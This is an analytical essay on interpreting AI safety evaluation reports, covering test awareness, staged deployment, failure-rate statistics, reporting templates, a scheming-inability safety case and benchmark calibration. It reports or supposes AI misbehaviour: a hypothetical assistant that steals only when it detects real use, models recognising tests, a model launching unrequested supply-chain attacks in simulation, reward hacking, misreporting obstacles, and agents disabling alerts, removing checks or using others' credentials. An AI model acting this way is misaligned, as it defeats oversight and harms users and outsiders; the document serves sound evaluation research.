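The test could still help a developer choose between two models, because OpenAI reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use, though six models is a small sample. It could not predict how often either model would ignore a warning. Training against the failures would also be risky, because an agent that learns to obey every warning in a file may become easier to attack with planted warnings.

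### Why a safe test differs from a dangerous situation

More realistic tests reduce these problems but arguably cannot remove them. A test of an untrusted system has to limit the harm the system can do. To be useful in real use, a system needs some power to affect the world, which also gives it some power to do harm. The test therefore always differs from real use in at least one way, and a capable system could look for that difference.

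Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant would steal from a customer's bank account. It can build a fake bank with a convincing website and let the assistant make payments there. An assistant disposed to steal only when it was not being tested would check whether the payments had effects elsewhere, such as confirmations from suppliers. It could behave well by default and steal only when it detected something that no test could contain, so it would not have to classify every situation correctly.

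Attempts to measure whether the assistant recognises tests face the same difficulty. The company could build a second false bank, label it "real use", and compare the assistant's behaviour in the two banks. If the assistant behaves the same in both, it may have recognised both as harmless. The company would have to give the assistant a real account, with nobody able to stop it, to know how it behaves under those conditions.

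This argument applies most strongly to a system that looks for differences as well as anyone could. Current models may not be that good at it, and testers can try to find out how good they are. For example, testers could give skilled people the same information as the model and ask them to find a way to tell safe tests from dangerous use. If the people fail, a model of similar ability probably would too, although it might notice something they overlooked.

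Testers can also remove simpler clues, such as a tool named "submit" or a date that does not fit. According to Kumari, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and backs them with realistic infrastructure. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether open models recognised a test depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Adding a realistic company inbox, for example, may do little good if no employer would assign the task. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also suggests limiting how much models learn about evaluations during training. OpenAI observes that a setting which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to keep doing this work.

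The second reply is to use evidence from inside the model. If researchers can find the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test, they can suppress it and see what the model does. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage Ivanov quotes, suppressing one such pattern made the model mention tests less and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, to a rate above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Other patterns and random controls had much smaller effects.

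This is good evidence that recognising tests had made Opus 4.6 look better than it was, and it gives some idea of how the model might behave without that recognition. It does not give an upper bound, because suppressing one pattern may leave others at work and may disturb the model in ways unrelated to tests. Researchers also have to find the pattern by comparing prompts they can safely run, so it may not be the one that separates a harmless situation from a dangerous one.

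The third reply is to extend the system's power in small steps, so that each stage of real use differs only a little from the one before. The company could let its assistant make payments of up to 10 dollars, then 100, then 1,000. If the company stops at the first theft it catches, and its monitor catches half of all thefts, it should expect no more than two thefts at any stage. Its expected loss would be at most 20 dollars at the first stage and 2,000 at the third. The company would also learn how the assistant behaves with real money, which it cannot learn from a false bank.

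A system that steals whenever it can would probably be caught at the first stage. One that steals only sums above 10,000 dollars would pass all three stages with a record like an honest assistant's. Smaller steps would not expose it, because the first payment large enough for it to steal would also be the first that could do serious damage. The company can stop raising the limit at an amount it could bear to lose and have an employee approve anything larger. The safety of larger payments would then depend on how well the employee checks them.

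## How to read a safety report built on chosen scenarios

A customer deciding whether to buy the office assistant sees only a report on the tests. The report describes some scenarios, gives scores and ends with a conclusion, and the customer has to work out how much of that conclusion the tests support.

### Seven things to look for

It helps to start with the claim and leave the scores until later, because the claim determines which scores matter. Suppose the company reports that its 1,000 further tests were all short chats, drawn at random. The customer could then make these notes, in this order:

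| What to find | What the customer finds |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | "Safe for office work", with no rate, comparison or limit |
| The conditions tested | 20 showcase scenarios and 1,000 short chats |
| The selection rule | Random for the chats, unknown for the showcase |
| The counts | No failures in 1,020 tests |
| The configuration | Tools on, short tasks, an employee present to answer questions |
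| The linking assumption | Unstated: that the assistant is as careful in long tasks, and when nobody is there |
| The strongest claim the evidence allows | At most 0.3 percent of short chats go wrong when an employee is present |

Qualifiers in a safety claim matter. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra, but only on "most" alignment evaluations. The same sentence, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A customer who relies on an agent's own account of its work would care more about that exception than about the rest of the sentence.

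A failure rate can be based on many more runs than scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the startup Gray Swan's results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8 percent "across 25 scenarios", compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One failure in 25 runs would be 4 percent, so 0.8 percent implies well over 100 runs, with the same scenarios repeated. Those runs are good evidence about the 25 scenarios but much weaker evidence about others. Even if Gray Swan had picked the 25 at random and Astra had never cheated in any of them, it might still cheat in up to 11 percent of the scenarios they were drawn from.

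### A favourable sentence from a system card

Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did at least about as well as Claude Opus 5 on "every prompt injection evaluation we report". These evaluations test how the model handles hostile instructions hidden in material it reads.

This claim compares the model with one earlier model, so it would be true whether both resisted nearly every attack or both gave in to half of them. The words "we report" limit the claim to the evaluations in the card. This wording is careful and doesn't suggest that Anthropic left out bad results, but a reader who wants to rule that out needs to know how many evaluations the company ran, because five good results mean little if they were selected from 20.

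What "similarly" means depends on the number of tests and failures. Suppose each model faced 200 injected instructions, and the true failure rate was 1 percent for the old model and 2 percent for the new one. We would expect two failures from the old model and four from the new one, which is too small a difference to show that the rates differ.

Anthropic ran its agent tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in settings where the model operates a computer, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Customers who have those safeguards will probably see fewer failures than the tests suggest. The comparison between the two models applies to these customers only if the safeguards help both models about equally and real attackers hide their instructions in much the same ways as Anthropic's testers did. The second condition is less likely to hold, because attackers change their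 methods when the old ones stop working.

The surrounding sentences report that Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5 or better in Anthropic's published tests, which were run without production safeguards. It does not support the claim that Opus 5.5 is safe against prompt injection, or even that it is a safer agent than Opus 5.

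### An alarming figure from a simulation

Readers can make the same mistake when the results are bad. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned task. The tests ran in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous hacking, turned off.

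The result firmly supports the claim that Astra, without those filters, can carry out a serious attack that nobody requested. Astra did so too often for it to be a fluke. That is enough to inform some decisions, such as whether to let a similar agent practise hacking on a machine with a live internet connection.

It also supports a comparison if there were enough runs. If the Institute had run each model 480 times, the figures would mean 140 attacks by one and 30 by the other, and chance could not explain the gap. But 7 attacks in 24 runs and 1 in 16 would round to the same percentages. With so few runs, two equally dangerous models would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about one time in twelve.

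Because the percentages include only completed attacks, even a gap too large to be due to chance could mean either that Sol was less willing to attack or that it tried as often and failed more. A reader who wants to know about willingness would need the number of attempts.

The 29.2 percent figure does not measure how often Astra attacks outsiders in actual use. To estimate that, we would need to know how often customers put Astra in such a situation, how many of its attacks the classifiers would stop, and whether it would act the same way outside a simulation. The rate also varies between test conditions. In the Institute's hacking tasks for OpenAI's own card for Astra, it was 12 percent when the instructions left internet access unclear.

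### Kaur's ladder of claims

Kaur offers a table, called a claims ladder, for deciding how strong a claim a clean result can support. Each column is a failure rate, and each row shows how many independent tests must all be passed to support a particular claim. The rows about odds compare the column's failure rate with half that rate.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
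|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound at 95 percent confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5 percent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

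The largest public test suite Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim in the first column but only the two weakest in the second. For the other claims in the second column, it can support only an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate in question is 1 in 100, a developer whose model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts may claim a tenfold shift in the odds, which Kaur considers a stronger statement than any in current system cards. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer may claim only that the model fails less than once in 174 prompts. Kaur wants developers to publish that bound instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

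Nobody knows a new model's true failure rate, so it is better to choose a column of the table by deciding which rate would be unacceptable. That might be 1 in 100 for misfiling a document, but even 1 in 100,000 could be too high for sending a payroll to a stranger.

The ladder deals only with chance, so even a result that supports its strongest claim is no evidence about kinds of requests the tests left out.

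### What a report would have to disclose

Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for every model and category of harm. The developer enters the exact number of tests and failures in the same unit, the number of answers sampled per prompt, and the correlation between related prompts, then uses these to calculate an upper bound with and without a correction for correlation. Other fields cover how often the procedure catches a model known to be unsafe and how often it raises a false alarm on an acceptable one. The developer then enters the strongest claim the design supports from the ladder.

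The remaining fields cover how well the test results apply to real use. The developer reports how much the test prompts differ from each kind of real traffic, whether the results hold when testers reword the prompts, and how the model performs against families of attack that are new to it. In the last field, the developer says whether the failure rate may be too low for any feasible benchmark to detect. If so, the developer should state that a test with no failures cannot certify safety in this category, and name the other evidence it relies on.

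Kaur says that developers already have all the data they need. That is true of the counts but doubtful for the false-alarm rate and the distance from real attacks, which are both hard to measure. The template also has no field for the scoring rule, the tools and safeguards in place, or how the testers chose their cases, all of which a reader needs. The scoring rule matters because, as Kaur explains, a stricter one changes the measured rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur addresses the choice of cases separately, by recommending that developers register their categories, sampling and decision rules in advance.

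Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta suggests that practice was far from this standard. The nine documents contained only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none described how much related tests depended on each other. They date from 2023 to May 2025, and some later documents do better. For example, OpenAI reported that 34 of 54,218 tasks were flagged in its replay of coding tasks with Astra.

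Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that gathers scores from leaderboards, developers and other sources into one record. They based the system on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with people who use the results. It traces each score to the exact test and scoring rule behind it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" can find out that the figure is its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500.

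| | Kaur's template | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | A clean result for one model and one harm | Any published score |
| Who fills it in | The developer | Mostly software, from public sources |
| Main question | How strong is the evidence? | Can others trace, repeat and compare the score? |
| Missing information | Leaves the record incomplete | Appears as a warning, and the record remains usable |
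| State in 2026 | A proposal | In operation, for 5,816 models |

Few developers adopted earlier checklists, because somebody had to fill them in by hand. Evaluation Cards were designed with that problem in mind, but as a result they can show only what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions such as commitments made before a test to separate registers, so a reader who wants to know the rule used to choose the scenarios will often have to look elsewhere.

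Their first results, from about 102,000 scores, are mostly about missing information. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. When a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of those settings and developers supplied none. Some of the gaps may be there because the software missed settings buried in long documents.

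Reuel and colleagues also found that for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported the result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold about half the time. Differences in setup may explain much of this disagreement, but a reader who has only the developer's score cannot tell how much another setup would change it.

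### Safety cases and the missing step

Unlike the other two formats, a safety case requires a developer, at least in principle, to argue that its results carry over to actual use, because it breaks the argument into claims and a reader can ask what supports each one.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. It claims first that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and second that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence for the second claim is the model's performance on proxy tasks, so the argument also assumes that a model that fails those tasks would lack the same abilities inside Google.

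Six outside reviewers spent about four months of working time on this case and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but found that the case did not define the system or its surroundings well enough to judge whether the tests matched them. "The model" could mean the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or a company with about 185,000 employees. The gaps they listed in the argument included missing "side warrants", their method's term for the reasons why a piece of evidence supports a claim. A safety case can therefore omit the linking assumption too, although the omission is easier to spot.

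The reviewers disputed the first part of the argument with two examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated two billion dollars or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost more than 460 million dollars. Neither case required stealth, only access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks. The Knight example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so they show that one bad change can do great damage, but not how often a model that meant to cause such damage would get past the same checks.

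The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original conclusion. Someone writing a counter-case about the use of evaluations can accept every test result and still object that the testers may have prompted the model badly, the model may have held back, or the proxy tasks may have demanded more than real sabotage would. This objection is especially strong against an argument from inability, where low scores are reassuring, because careless testing makes the model look safer. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability always fails the tasks, and a model with it fails them 30 percent of the time because of poor prompting. The failures would then be only about 3.3 times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it.

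The reviewers likewise asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if the claim were true. Two of them tried to answer this with a formal theory of confirmation. They found that this helped their thinking, but they could not use its outputs directly. This is a reason to be cautious about Kaur's template too, since a calculated likelihood ratio is no better than the estimates that go into it.

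The reviewers also recommend that a developer state which observations would make its safety case invalid. DeepMind is working to give its models more situational awareness because it makes them more useful, so the argument used for one model is weaker for the next.

Splitting the argument into claims also lets readers disagree with part of it. In its August risk report, Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment. One rests on its alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training and how it trained the current models. A reader who thinks the models recognised the assessment as a test can disregard that argument and judge how well the other three support the claim. Anthropic makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which its tests could more easily miss.

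### "Safer", or "better on these tests"

Critics want developers to state their conclusions more narrowly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent covered only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. The designers of only 34 percent stated which risks they had left out. Yu and colleagues object to describing resistance to specific prompts as general safety, and want evaluators to write "observed frequency" rather than "probability". By the same reasoning, a developer whose new model scores higher should call it "better on these tests" rather than "safer".

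Their remedy is to weight benchmark results by how common each kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using shares from the public WildChat conversations. Two of the four frequencies they published do not follow from the formula, so the table shows both the published values and those the formula gives.

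| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered per 100,000 requests, recalculated | As published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 percent | 0.05 percent | 1.1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1 percent | 0.14 percent | 6.9 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6 percent | 0.79 percent | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 percent | 5.93 percent | 901 | 120 |

The corrected figures support their main point. The model refused more than 80 percent of requests in every category, but it would answer about 800 times as many requests about sexual content as about self-harm. The correction also changes which category is worst. The method has its own linking assumption, which is that the model refuses requests as users word them as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. It also counts every unrefused request equally, regardless of how much harm the answer could do.

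In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI accepts that it cannot put a model in every situation and has to rely on proxies. It uses fixed tests to track known problems from one model to the next, and observes training and real use to cover a wider range of tasks. Observation helps because it can catch failures in scenarios that few testers would have thought to write. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an internal example in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert.

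OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement data without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that such results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

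OpenAI argues that the three methods together are stronger evidence than any one alone. That holds as long as they do not all fail for the same reason. If a model recognises both the fixed tests and the audits, good audit results add little to good results on the fixed tests. OpenAI warns that the grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

In a research paper on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous question at first and answer it after the user has reframed it several times. In Anthropic's own results, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus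 5 to single messages, mainly about illegal substances, but did better in long conversations about biological weapons. A reader with only the single-message score would have missed that improvement. Longer tests match real use more closely, but they still depend on which conversations the testers choose.

The two sides disagree mostly about the summary sentence. Developers can fairly reply that someone must decide whether to release a model, and that "better on these tests" leaves the decision to readers who know less than the developer. "Safer" seems justified when the developer has checked that the scores predict how the model behaves in use. OpenAI has some evidence of this for its "Respecting Warnings" test, where models with better scores also tended to do better in real coding work. It could reasonably write "probably safer at respecting warnings in coding tasks, judging by six earlier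 models". Without such a check, only the critics' wording, "better on these tests", is accurate.

### What developers have reason to withhold

A full report could expose private email, spoil the tests for later models or teach attackers how a jailbreak works. These are good reasons to withhold prompts and transcripts, but a developer can usually still publish the number of runs, the number of failures, the selection rule and whether the safeguards were on.

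Outsiders can sometimes examine evidence that the public cannot see. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep hidden collections of test prompts and control access to them. In OpenAI's pilot, Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that strong red-teaming does not bring out such behaviour. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, and it will list the questions it could not assess. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

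Regulators can ask for more detail than developers publish. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to evaluating their most powerful models with high scientific and technical rigour. That rigour includes external validity, internal validity (whether the result is correct for the test itself) and reproducibility. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and can show it details they don't publish. Test scores alone would not demonstrate external validity. A developer would also have to describe how the tests differ from use and give the AI Office a reason to believe that those differences do not change the result.
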